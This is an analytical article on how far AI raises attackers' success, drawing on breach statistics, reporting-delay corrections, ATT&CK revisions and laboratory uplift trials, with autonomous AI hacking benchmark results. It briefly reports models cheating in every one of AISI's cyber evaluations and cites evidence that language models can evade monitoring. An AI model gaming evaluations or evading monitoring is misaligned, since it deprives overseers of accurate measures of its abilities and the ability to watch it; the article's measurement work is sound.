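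The cost of AI to attackers is hard to establish even with good records. In one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. At assumed prices of $0.30 and $3 per million tokens, that would cost $420 and $4,200 respectively. Either amount is small compared with the salaries of a team of intruders, but it may be more than a small firm's data are worth to a criminal. Some attackers pay nothing because they steal access. Matthews reports that some businesses were charged more than $100,000 in a single day after criminals hijacked their cloud accounts to run AI. Treating these bills as the attackers' costs would overstate what the attackers spent and overlook the harm to the account owners.

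Claims about skill have the least evidence. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) says that such frameworks lower the skill attackers need, and ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) describes a tool that automates hacking even for people with minimal computer skills. But the best-documented user is a spy group with its own malware, and Murray and colleagues' models gave beginners no consistent advantage. Testing the claim would require knowing what particular beginners could do before they had the framework, perhaps from their earlier failed attacks.

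Failed attacks are also needed to calculate the success rate, but incident data mostly lack them because many records begin with a confirmed break-in. The frameworks' noisiness could help researchers, because an agent that tries to enter hundreds of organisations leaves recognisable traces at the ones where it fails. Security companies that watch many networks could therefore count its failures as well as its successes. They would have to do the same for attackers without such tools, whose failures are harder to notice.

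## Are the kinds of attack that use AI most becoming more common?

If AI makes attacks succeed more often, the entry methods attackers use it for most should grow fastest among breaches. Researchers can look for this indirect sign even without records of failed attacks. Verizon's report allows a rough version of this test because it contains both the company's own breach records and technique data from the accounts Anthropic banned.

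### Two sets of percentages

In the banned-account data, Verizon counted 837 observations of techniques for getting into a victim's systems. Phishing made up 44% of them and exploiting software flaws 32%, which leaves at most 24% for logging in with stolen credentials. Verizon also sorted its breaches by how the attackers got in, excluding those caused by employees' mistakes or misuse of their access.

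| Way in | Share of AI-assisted observations | Share of breaches, 2025 report | Share of breaches, 2026 report | AI share ÷ 2025 breach share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 44% | 16% | 16% | 2.75 |
| Exploiting software flaws | 32% | 20% | 31% | 1.6 |
| Stolen credentials | at most 24% | 22% | 13% (16% on the old categories) | at most 1.1 |

The fall in stolen credentials is partly due to a change in how Verizon classifies breaches. This year it began to track, as a separate way in, pretexting, in which the attacker deceives somebody in a live exchange such as a phone call. Pretexting accounts for 6% of breaches, some of which Verizon would previously have counted as stolen credentials.

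Phishing made up 44% of what attackers asked AI about, but the test requires the share of phishing attacks that used AI. A common kind of attack will produce many requests even if few of the people who carry it out use AI. The last column roughly adjusts for this by dividing by the share of breaches, and phishing still comes first.

If AI helped equally with every kind of attack, phishing, where attackers appear to use it most, should have grown most, and stolen credentials, where they appear to use it least, should have grown least. Stolen credentials' share of attacks did shrink, as predicted. But phishing's share didn't change while that of software flaws rose by 55%, the reverse of the prediction for those two. Three categories provide only a weak test, because three of their six possible orders match the prediction at least as well as the observed order does.

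The figures are evidence against AI having a large and uniform effect on success. They are consistent with AI helping attackers exploit flaws much more than it helps them write emails, and also with AI helping with neither.

### Why a flat share for phishing is weak evidence

Attackers have adopted AI for email. Verizon's *Stack your cybersecurity knowledge—and watch attacks topple* (2025) reported that AI-written text in malicious emails had doubled in two years, from about 5% to about 10% according to Tenable (2025), a security company that contributes data to Verizon. Breaches from phishing stayed stable over the same period, according to CIO Dive, and a Verizon vice-president called the effect of AI on breaches "limited". In this year's report, Verizon suggests that AI may help less experienced groups write better in their victims' language without making more victims fall for the message.

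That may be right, but the rise in the AI-written share of emails from 5% to 10% is too small to settle it. If AI-written emails succeed twice as often as others, the rise would make phishing as a whole succeed only about 5% more often (1.10 ÷ 1.05). If nothing else changed, phishing's share of breaches would then go from 16% to 16.6%. To raise that share by a whole point, about the margin of error Verizon gives for its breach figures, AI-written emails would have to succeed 2.6 times as often as others.

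The test becomes much stronger once most attackers use AI. If AI's share of malicious email rose from 10% to 50%, the same doubling of success would lift phishing to about 21% of breaches, an increase that would be hard for Verizon to miss. It is unclear whether AI's share came anywhere near 50% in 2025.

When one share rises, the others must fall overall, so phishing breaches had to grow as fast as total breaches to stay at 16%. Among breaches that did not begin with a software flaw, phishing's share rose from 20% (16 of 80) to 23% (16 of 69).

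Raw counts would avoid this problem but create a worse one, because they also rise when Verizon collects more data. The 2025 report had 12,195 confirmed breaches (Alger, 2025, *Verizon 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report shows rise in cyberattacks*), and this year's has more than 22,000. With phishing at a steady 16% of breaches, the number of phishing breaches would have risen by about 80%, but Verizon attributes the larger total to new contributors and to collecting more data in bulk.

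Some of the phishing that AI helped with may not appear in Verizon's data, which excludes attacks on individuals that caused no loss to an organisation, such as an email used to empty someone's personal bank account. Verizon says that AI could have made fraud against individuals more successful without its breach records showing it. Anthropic's records don't have this limit, but nobody has published how many of the phishing requests were for this kind of fraud.

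Attackers may also have moved from email to the telephone, but Verizon's account is inconsistent. It describes pretexting's share as roughly the same as the year before in one passage and refers to a substantial increase in another. If pretexting did increase, deception as a whole grew, and a test limited to phishing would miss that growth.

### What else could explain the rise in exploited flaws

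The 11-point rise in breaches through software flaws has several possible causes besides AI. One is that organisations had more flaws to fix. Verizon tracks the flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The median organisation had 16 of these to fix in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 to 43 days, and organisations fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38%.

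Multiplying the number of flaws by the days each stays open gives a crude measure of exposure:

2024: 11 flaws × 32 days = 352 flaw-days
2025: 16 flaws × 43 days = 688 flaw-days

Exposure therefore almost doubled, although the product of two medians is only a rough guide to any real organisation. Between the two reports, the ratio of breaches through flaws to all other breaches rose by 80%, from 20:80 to 31:69. These increases are close enough that, if break-ins rise in proportion to exposure, attackers could have produced the whole change without AI or any other new tools.

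Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) similarly interprets the figures as a growing load of urgent repairs that security teams can't keep up with. Tenable sells software for managing security flaws, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

Slow repairs don't explain the whole trend, though. Exploitation had already risen by 34%, to 20%, in the previous report, even though Verizon found that organisations fixed flaws faster in 2024 than in either of the two years before. Something else was driving attackers towards software flaws then, and it may have continued.

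Adjusting for the number of urgent flaws could also remove part of AI's effect. A flaw enters the KEV catalogue because attackers have exploited it, so the catalogue would grow faster if AI helped them exploit more flaws.

A few big campaigns could also account for much of the rise. In July 2025, for example, Chinese groups used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to enter hundreds of networks. Verizon counts victims rather than campaigns, and it has expanded its bulk collection of data on large extortion and espionage campaigns. If 1,500 of the roughly 20,000 breaches came from a few such campaigns, excluding them would lower exploitation's share from 31% to about 25% and remove half the rise. Verizon doesn't publish a figure that excludes the largest campaigns.

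Later data on the flaws themselves are mixed. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports findings for the first half of 2026 from VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws. The median time between a flaw's publication and its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. The share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%, so the speed-up must have come from flaws they first exploited after publication. That fits Google's suspicion that attackers use AI to study newly published fixes. But the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication held steady at around 200.

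VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. That was 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier, because the number published grew faster than the number exploited. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI tools, or 1.3%, which is close to the overall rate. Even if all 14 are among the 495, flaws known to have been found with AI make up less than 3% of those newly exploited, so AI-driven discovery can't yet have contributed much to break-ins. The figures don't show how often attackers used AI to write exploits for flaws that others had found.

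### A comparison that would do better

Verizon's report warns that its methods can establish correlation only. A before-and-after comparison of several kinds of attack would come closer to showing cause. Researchers would sort kinds of attack into AI-heavy and AI-light ones, count the breaches of each kind before and after attackers took up AI, and compare the growth:

relative growth = (AI-heavy after ÷ AI-heavy before) ÷ (AI-light after ÷ AI-light before)

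Economists call this comparison of growth in AI-heavy and AI-light attacks a difference-in-differences design. The AI-light kinds are the baseline, since better reporting or a general rise in crime should affect both groups. If AI-heavy breaches rise from 200 to 300 and AI-light ones from 100 to 120, the relative growth is 1.5 ÷ 1.2, or 1.25. That means there are 25% more AI-heavy breaches than if they had grown at the same rate as AI-light ones.

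Verizon's published shares can go straight into the formula because the total number of breaches cancels out. The result depends heavily on which kind of attack phishing is compared with. With software flaws as the AI-light kind, phishing's relative growth is 1 ÷ 1.55, or 0.65, a 35% relative decline. With stolen credentials, under the old categories, it is 1 ÷ 0.73, or 1.38, a 38% relative increase. One analyst could report that AI does nothing for phishing and another that it helps a great deal, using the same table.

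To choose between them, researchers would need to know which comparison would have kept pace with phishing if nobody had used AI. The design's central assumption, usually called parallel trends, is that the chosen comparison would have done so. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether the two kinds of attack moved together in earlier years. Software flaws did not move with phishing. Their share grew by 34% in the previous report, and if it had grown by 34% again, it would have reached about 27% this year. Only about four of the 11 points would then need a new explanation.

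As in the earlier comparisons, any AI use in the AI-light group shrinks the measured effect. If AI doubles the success of anyone who uses it, and half the attackers in the heavy group and a fifth of those in the light group use it, breaches rise by 50% in the heavy group and 20% in the light group, as in the invented example above. The true doubling then shows up as a 25% difference between the groups.

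Attackers who switch methods cause an error in the other direction. Suppose there are 100 phishing breaches and 100 through stolen passwords, and AI persuades the attackers behind ten of the password breaches to use phishing instead. There are now 110 phishing breaches and 90 password breaches, so the relative growth is 1.1 ÷ 0.9, or 1.22, although there are still 200 breaches in total. Researchers should report the total alongside the comparison.

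The records also have to stay comparable, which would mean using the same contributors and categories throughout and counting each campaign once as a check on the count per victim. The ranking by AI use should use data from several AI companies, not just Anthropic. Researchers should settle the ranking before they look at the breach figures, so that they don't pick the grouping that gives the answer they expect.

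Narrower comparisons might make the assumptions easier to accept. If AI helps phishers mainly by making their writing fluent, its effect should be largest in countries whose languages foreign criminals used to write badly. Researchers could compare the growth of phishing in those countries with its growth in English-speaking ones. In Verizon's data for this year, 28% of breaches in Europe, the Middle East and Africa began with phishing, compared with 12% in North America. That gap may be much older than AI, or may reflect who contributes data in each region, so only a change in it would be informative.

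Software flaws are harder to account for because the number being published is changing so quickly. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that high-risk flaws published per month rose from 131 in January 2026 to 350 in August. A comparison that ignored this growth would attribute break-ins to attackers' AI when they happened because defenders had more flaws to repair.

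No one seems to have published a study of this design using breach records. Verizon has nearly two decades of breach data, so the main obstacle is probably the measure of AI use, which covers only one company's models and about one year.

### How 31% became an AI statistic

Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) stated that 31% of breaches start with exploited flaws "in an AI world" and described attackers using AI to cut the time they need to exploit known flaws from months to hours. The 31% covers every breach that began with an exploited flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI, and Verizon's report does not estimate how many of those breaches involved AI.

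The next day the figure appeared in CGTN's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, report says* (2026), which credited Reuters. Its opening sentence referred to "AI-detected vulnerabilities", although Verizon's breach records don't identify who or what found a flaw. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* went further, with a headline claiming that AI had helped hackers exploit flaws in 31% of recent breaches. Thailand's national cybersecurity team, ThaiCERT, repeated the claim in *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), with Hackread as its only source. The body of ThaiCERT's notice correctly gives 31% as the share of breaches that involved exploiting software flaws.

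TelecomTV's headline, *AI impact makes vulnerability exploitation top cause of data breaches*, makes a subtler mistake. It presents AI as the reason exploitation came first, which Verizon's data can't show, though it doesn't imply that AI was used in all of the 31%. Computer Weekly's headline, *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches*, reports the finding without giving a cause.

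Taken literally, Hackread's headline means that AI was involved in about 6,200 of the 20,000 breaches that Verizon sorted by how the attackers got in. The true number could be a small fraction of that. The error is easy to believe because a separate IBM study found that attackers used AI in one in four breaches. Only IBM had tried to count such breaches, but a reader who saw both figures might think that two independent studies roughly agreed.

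## How late does the evidence arrive?

The breaches behind Verizon's 31% all happened before November 2025. None of them could have involved Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, or the agent frameworks that attackers took up in the autumn. Verizon acknowledged in its press release that the data predate the latest models. Every dataset of attacks has a gap like this, because somebody has to discover an attack, report it, add it to a dataset and publish the results. If an attack involves a new technique, analysts may also have to wait for MITRE to give the technique an entry.

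### From break-in to publication

Dwell time is how long an intruder spends in a network before anyone notices. Mandiant found a median dwell time of 14 days in its 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. If an intrusion began on 31 October 2025, the last day Verizon's report covers, a typical victim would have noticed it on 14 November.

Spies stay much longer, with a median of 122 days. The median was the same for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at companies under false identities. A victim of such an intrusion would have noticed it on about 2 March 2026. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a back door that attackers hide on network equipment, averaged 393 days, which would delay discovery until late November 2026, six months after Verizon published. Real dwell times are probably longer, since these figures leave out intruders nobody has found yet.

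Extortion comes to light quickly, partly because the criminals announce themselves. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim first heard of the attack from the attackers. The most recent months of any dataset built from victims' records will therefore overrepresent ransomware relative to espionage. This skew matters for measuring AI use because spies ran two of the best-documented operations that used AI agents, GTG-1002 and Vapor Panda's ARTEX campaign.

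Late discovery also makes the record less detailed. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, and more than half of the espionage cases lasted longer than that. By the time investigators arrive, the logs that show how the intruder got in may be gone, in which case the list of techniques starts partway through the attack. The timings that might have revealed an AI agent may be gone too.

The evidence also depends on the victim reporting the attack. American states have breach notification laws, and Maine has required companies since 2019 to report a breach within 30 days of discovering it. Even so, *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) found that the time between a breach and its notification was lengthening across eight states. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (Xu, Sun and Zhao, 2024) shows how slowly such reports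 accumulate. (IBNR is an insurance term that means "incurred but not reported".) Of the American breaches that happened in January 2022, 5 became public that month and 18 more in February, and the total reached 91 by the end of December. A count made at the end of February would have included about a quarter of that total.

Verizon then spends the months after October collecting cases from its contributors, anonymising and combining them, analysing the data and writing the report. It published the report on 19 May 2026, 200 days after the newest breach covered and more than 18 months after the oldest. If contributors sent their last cases in January, a typical espionage intrusion from late October would have missed the report. The intrusion would not be in the next edition's main analysis either, because that should cover incidents from 1 November 2025 onwards, although Verizon uses earlier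 years in its trend graphs.

The account data that Anthropic gave Verizon are more recent. They run to February 2026, about 11 weeks before publication, because an AI company can ban an account without waiting for a victim to notice an attack.

The other large datasets have similar gaps. The FBI has traced ARTEX attacks back to at least August 2026, and the table shows how long before then each dataset ends.

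| Records | Newest month covered | Months before August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon's breaches | October 2025 | 10 |
| Mandiant's investigations | December 2025 | 8 |
| IBM's breaches | February 2026 | 6 |
| Anthropic's accounts, as given to Verizon | February 2026 | 6 |
| Anthropic's accounts, full year | March 2026 | 5 |
| VulnCheck's exploited flaws | June 2026 | 2 |
| Google's exploited flaws | August 2026 | 0 |

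The only two datasets that extend past April count exploited flaws, not techniques. Evidence about the autumn comes from official warnings and accounts of single campaigns, which can appear within weeks but don't count attacks consistently.

If Verizon keeps to its calendar, its 2027 edition will cover attacks up to 31 October 2026. That includes the first two months of the rise that Britain's NCSC has reported, and Vapor Panda's 11-day burst of attacks. But both fall at the end of the period, for which the fewest reports will have arrived. The 2028 edition will be the first to cover attacks from November 2026 onwards.

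### Why recent months look quiet

Epidemiologists have the same problem with disease counts. Influenza reports typically take days to arrive, tuberculosis reports months and AIDS reports sometimes years, according to *Nowcast-It*, which describes software for correcting such delays. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the newest cases are always under-represented, an effect called right-truncation. A steady outbreak therefore seems to be fading, and health officials who trust the latest numbers may relax too early.

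The usual correction, called nowcasting, starts from older periods whose reports have all come in. These show what share of cases normally arrives within a day, a week or a month. Then

estimated total = number reported so far ÷ share normally reported by that age

In an example from Johnson and colleagues, 4 cases have arrived so far. Normally 40% of cases arrive that quickly, so the estimated total is 4 ÷ 0.40, or 10.

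Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, applied this method to a commercial database of cyber incidents. The raw counts suggested that attacks had declined in recent months, but the corrected counts showed an increase. Earlier studies of American breach notifications had disagreed about whether breaches were becoming more common. Avanzi and colleagues allowed for reporting delays, used consistent sources, and found that breaches were roughly stable before 2020 and rose afterwards.

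The correction is unreliable for the newest months, when few reports have arrived. Of the 91 breaches in January 2022, only 5 (5.5%) were public by the end of the month. In February, 10 of that month's breaches became public, so an analyst who used January's share would have estimated 182 for the month. By the end of the year, the actual number was 75. Xu and colleagues counted 155 breaches that both happened and became public in December 2022. Using January's share again would give an estimate of about 2,800, more than three times the 859 breaches in their entire six-year dataset. Analysts get steadier estimates by pooling many months, but one unusual month can still mislead them.

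*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a study of deepfakes that used the same correction on records of AI incidents, multiplying the count for the latest month by up to five. This also magnifies chance variation, so at a factor of five, two extra reports add ten incidents to the estimate.

Delays can also change over time. Sangari and Dallal modelled delays as a mixture of short and long ones, and the average short delay rose from less than 60 days in early 2016 to around 140 days in early 2018. If the share of attacks reported within six months falls from 40% to 30% and analysts keep dividing by 40%, their estimates will be a quarter too low. Sangari and Dallal tested their method by predicting how much each count would rise over the following year. Predictions from the data available at the end of 2017 were too low for the more recent months, while those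 from a year later were mostly too high.

To keep the correction up to date, analysts need to know when each attack entered the dataset as well as when it happened. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) tracked when events entered a database of armed conflicts by saving a copy every week for about a year and noting the first copy in which each event appeared. Anyone who maintains a dataset of cyberattacks could do the same.

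### When new kinds of attack take longer to appear

Dividing by the usual share works for totals, but it can fail to show whether attackers are doing something new. New kinds of attack may take longer to reach the record, since security software has no rules for spotting them and investigators may not recognise them.

Suppose 300 attacks happen in a month, and 30 of them are of new kinds. Some time later, victims have reported 40% of the ordinary attacks but only 20% of the new ones.

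| | Attacks | Share reported so far | In the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 270 | 40% | 108 |
| New in kind | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| All | 300 | 38% | 114 |

The record contains 6 new attacks out of 114, or about 5%, but the true share is 10%. Dividing both counts by the usual 40% gives 15 out of 285, which is still about 5%, because a correction that treats all attacks alike changes the total but not the share.

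The general rule is easiest to state in odds, meaning the number of new attacks for each ordinary one:

recorded odds = true odds × (share of new attacks reported ÷ share of ordinary attacks reported)

Here the true odds are 1 to 9, and the new attacks arrive half as fast, so the recorded odds are 1 to 18.

In a dataset covering several years, the older months would be complete and would show the true 10%, while the latest month would show 5%. An analyst could conclude that the new kind of attack was dying out. The delay could also hide real growth. If the true share had doubled to 20% in the latest month, the record would contain 12 attacks of the new kind and 96 ordinary ones, a share of 11%, which looks almost the same as the 10% of earlier months.

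With the correct share, analysts would divide the 6 new attacks by 20% instead of 40% and get the right answer, 30. But they can learn the 20% only from new attacks that are old enough for all the reports to have arrived, and at first there are none. The estimate would also be rough, because chance alone typically moves a count of 6 by about 2.4 either way. Dividing by 20% turns that into 12, so the estimate could easily be anywhere from 18 to 42.

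### When the catalogue changes

Even a report published promptly can't record a technique that the catalogue lacks. According to SCYTHE, a security-testing company, the April 2026 edition of ATT&CK added entries called Query Public AI Services and Generate Content to reflect attackers' use of AI. Google had described attackers using its Gemini model in January 2025, so these entries took at least 15 months to arrive. Orchestration, which Anthropic had observed in September 2025, still had no entry when Guru and colleagues published in June 2026. MITRE added its next batch of AI techniques in October.

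A new entry can create a false trend. Attackers were using AI to write text long before April 2026, but a dataset that coded each attack with the edition current at the time would show Generate Content rising from zero that month.

MITRE's *Version History* lists a new version every spring and autumn since 2021, so any study of a full year spans at least one revision. Anthropic's account data cover a year in which three versions were current. Anthropic avoided a break in its series by coding every account to version 18. But MITRE replaced that version five weeks before Anthropic published its analysis, so newer attacks coded to the current version will be hard to compare with Anthropic's data.

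The April 2026 revision was unusually disruptive. It split Defense Evasion into Stealth, which covers hiding malicious activity, and Defense Impairment, which covers disabling or weakening security tools. According to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, Stealth kept the old tactic's ID, TA0005, and Defense Impairment received a new one. Impair Defenses (T1562) and two of its sub-techniques became a single technique, T1685.

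Both of the old labels were among the most common in Anthropic's data. If a program tracked T1562 across the revision, its count of that label would drop to zero. The error for TA0005 would be harder to notice. Suppose 84 of 100 attackers practise defence evasion, and 20 of those 84 do so only by switching off security tools. After the revision, TA0005 would cover 64 attackers, almost a quarter fewer, although none had changed methods.

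Adding the figures for the two new tactics doesn't restore the old figure, because many attackers use both. If 64 of 100 attackers hide their activity and 55 interfere with security tools, the sum is 119. To avoid counting attackers twice, analysts need lists of the attackers who used each tactic. Published percentages, such as those in Splunk's dataset, aren't enough.

Companies will also switch at different times. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* tells customers that they can no longer label a new or edited detection rule with a tactic or technique from an earlier edition, and explains how to find and relabel the old rules. A dataset that combines many companies' alerts from 2026 may therefore contain both old and new labels for the same behaviour.

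The most reliable solution is to relabel old attacks under the new edition. Das and colleagues labelled their 150 reports, published between 2015 and 2026, under version 19.1, and called this the most challenging part of their work. They also tested whether language models could check such labels, and the best model scored 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement) against the labels the human coders agreed on after discussion. Models could therefore reduce the work of rechecking old datasets after each revision, though Das and colleagues still consider expert review essential.

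### Does AI shorten the delays?

AI will probably make attacks come to light sooner, because the agent frameworks are noisy and an AI company can see an attacker preparing malware before there is any victim. Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002 about two months after discovering the campaign. Some news came even faster in the autumn of 2026. Martin's article of 24 November mentions a compromise of the European Commission the month before, reportedly carried out with ARTEX.

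Defenders were also improving before the frameworks spread. Mandiant found that victims detected 52% of intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43% in 2024. Yet the median dwell time rose that year, which Mandiant thinks is probably due to the number of espionage and North Korean cases. A change in the mix of attackers can therefore raise dwell time even when detection improves.

Faster attacks can shorten dwell time without any improvement in defence. If an AI agent lets a ransomware gang finish in one day instead of ten, the ransom note arrives nine days earlier. The attack enters the record sooner, but the victim has less time to respond.

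Attackers who care about secrecy may use AI to hide for longer. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites evidence from Rodriguez and colleagues that language models can evade monitoring. AI companies can see attacks early, but this helps outsiders only when a company publishes what it has seen.

Quicker discovery would not make the annual reports much more current. Even if every victim had noticed its intruder on the first day, the newest breach in Verizon's report would still have been 200 days old at publication, because the report takes that long to compile. But the last months of the data would be more complete, and the bias against espionage would shrink.

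Faster evidence could also distort comparisons if only AI-driven attacks come to light sooner. In the example of 300 attacks, suppose the 30 new ones are noisy AI attacks and victims have reported 60% of them, compared with 40% of the rest. The record would then contain 18 AI attacks out of 126, or 14%, when the true share is 10%. This could explain part of the rise that the NCSC has described since September. If so, AI's share of the recorded attacks from September should fall over the coming months, as slower reports of ordinary intrusions arrive.

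## What do laboratory studies of uplift show that incident data cannot?

In a laboratory, researchers don't have to wait for victims to report attacks or guess which attackers used AI. They recruit people, give them the same hacking tasks on a practice network, and decide at random who may use AI. The people without AI are the baseline. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in skill, ambition and everything else, so

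average uplift = average result with AI − average result without AI

Real attackers choose for themselves whether to use AI, so the same subtraction can mislead.

Researchers call these experiments human uplift studies. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run them. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and biology was the most common subject.

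### RAND's trial

The main randomised trial on hacking is RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned it to learn how much AI helps non-expert attackers. The trial tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants worked through three attack chains, each a series of questions leading from the start of an attack to its end.

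AI raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for participants with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Few of the differences in completion were statistically significant.

An 18-point gain would matter if it were real, but the trial was probably too small to confirm it. Suppose each group had 40 novices, and 30% finished without AI and 48% with it. The margin of error would be about 21 points, so the true effect could range from a 3-point loss to a 39-point gain. Researchers would need about 110 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point gain.

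AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave novices some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, but helped them less with later questions.

Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences weren't statistically significant either. The comparison leaves out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slow beginners finish who would otherwise have given up, their long times would make the AI group look slower, and the true gain in speed would be larger than measured.

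Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those (about one in five of the whole AI group) had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measures the help people get from commercial models with safeguards on. Attackers who run an uncensored model would face fewer refusals, though the model might also be weaker.

### A larger effect with a coding agent

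Yu, Zhang and colleagues reported a much larger effect in *Beyond Automation* (November 2026). They matched 40 people in 20 pairs, mainly by penetration testing experience. One randomly chosen person in each pair could use Claude Code running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Everyone had eight hours to find as many weaknesses as possible in identical copies of a network.

| | With AI | Without AI |
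|---|---|---|
| Valid findings per person (mean) | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Valid findings per person (median) | 14 | 2 |
| People who found a weakness inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Highest individual score for severity | 135 | 158 |
| People who attacked systems outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The gap between people with and without AI in reaching the internal network is 50 percentage points. With such small groups the margin of error is about 26 points, but even the low end, 24 points, is larger than the gain RAND found for novices. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI found more weaknesses, but the best individual score belonged to someone without AI.

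Several differences between the trials could explain why their results differ. RAND's participants used models from 2025 as chatbots, while participants in the newer trial, by Yu and colleagues, had an agent that could run commands itself. Yu and colleagues also recruited people who had done penetration testing, and they counted every weakness found, so participants got credit for partial progress. Neither trial shows which difference mattered most. The newer trial's setup is closer to what attackers used in the autumn of 2026, when Vapor Panda's attack software ran largely on a DeepSeek model.

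It is still unclear whether beginners or experts gain more from AI. RAND's results hint that beginners do. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, found that experts gained more when it compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams, according to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). But the teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so the weaker teams that used it may have differed in other ways from the weaker teams that didn't.

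One possible reason for the disagreement is that hacking and using AI are separate skills. In Tang, Janis and colleagues' *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), 41 people used an AI assistant during a 24-hour contest. Some participants who knew a lot about AI but little about hacking got competitive scores, and poor prompts often held teams back more than the model did. The study had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't measure uplift.

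Researchers can also test each person both with and without AI. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy: How Humans and AI Team Up in Reverse Engineering* (2025) describes a study in which 24 experts and 24 novices each solved two puzzles about how a program works, one with AI and one without. This design controls for differences between people, but the two puzzles have to be equally hard. According to Yu and colleagues, the benefits of AI varied with expertise, and unreliable answers could cancel them out.

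### Models tested alone

Many of the most striking laboratory results come from tests with no human participants. These measure what a model can do by itself, not uplift. Current models do very well:

| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's own challenges | Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6 | Solved every challenge, each in under an hour |
| AISI's "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 attempts |
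| AISI's "The Last Ones" | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| AISI's "Zero Energy", a better-defended network | GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes |
| AISI's "Zero Energy" | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 attempts |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber, real products with no planted flaws | GPT-6 Astra | 63% of easy tasks, 30% of medium, 39% of hard, none of the "elite" |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the results for "The Last Ones", an attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the harder network, and the count of 12 comes from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run cost about $50 in computing. The FrontierCyber figures are from *Assessing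 GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks.

Each of these results has limitations. AISI switched off the safeguards that public users face, and Thesis9 reports that a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some recorded successes may not reflect the skill being tested. GPT-6 Astra also did better on Irregular's hard tasks than on its medium ones, which suggests that tasks that seem harder to people are not reliably harder for models.

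The limits of AI hacking ability are changing quickly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model struggled to attack well-defended targets, coordinate long attacks and avoid detection. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed Astra because it had reached critical hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

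A test of a model alone can still say something about uplift if researchers know how people do on the same task. Someone who starts the model and then leaves it to work should do as well as the model does alone, so

uplift ≥ model's success rate alone − person's success rate without AI

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026) reports that Claude Code solved every challenge from RAND's human trial for less than $20 in total, using simple prompts that contained no hacking expertise. Almost no one in the trial had finished the harder chains, so uplift on those chains for a beginner who could install Claude Code would be close to 100 percentage points, even though the trial itself found almost no uplift.

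This reasoning assumes that people using a model do at least as well as the model would alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that models working alone often did better than novices using the same kinds of model. People can also do better than a model alone. In Yu and colleagues' study, the agent working alone found 22 weaknesses, more than the average participant with AI, but never got into the internal network, while 13 of the 20 people using the same model did. However, they ran the agent alone only once, and an agent with the same 65% chance of success as the people would fail a single run about a third of the time.

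### The laboratory and the field, point by point

| | Randomised trial | Model tested alone | Incident data |
|---|---|---|---|
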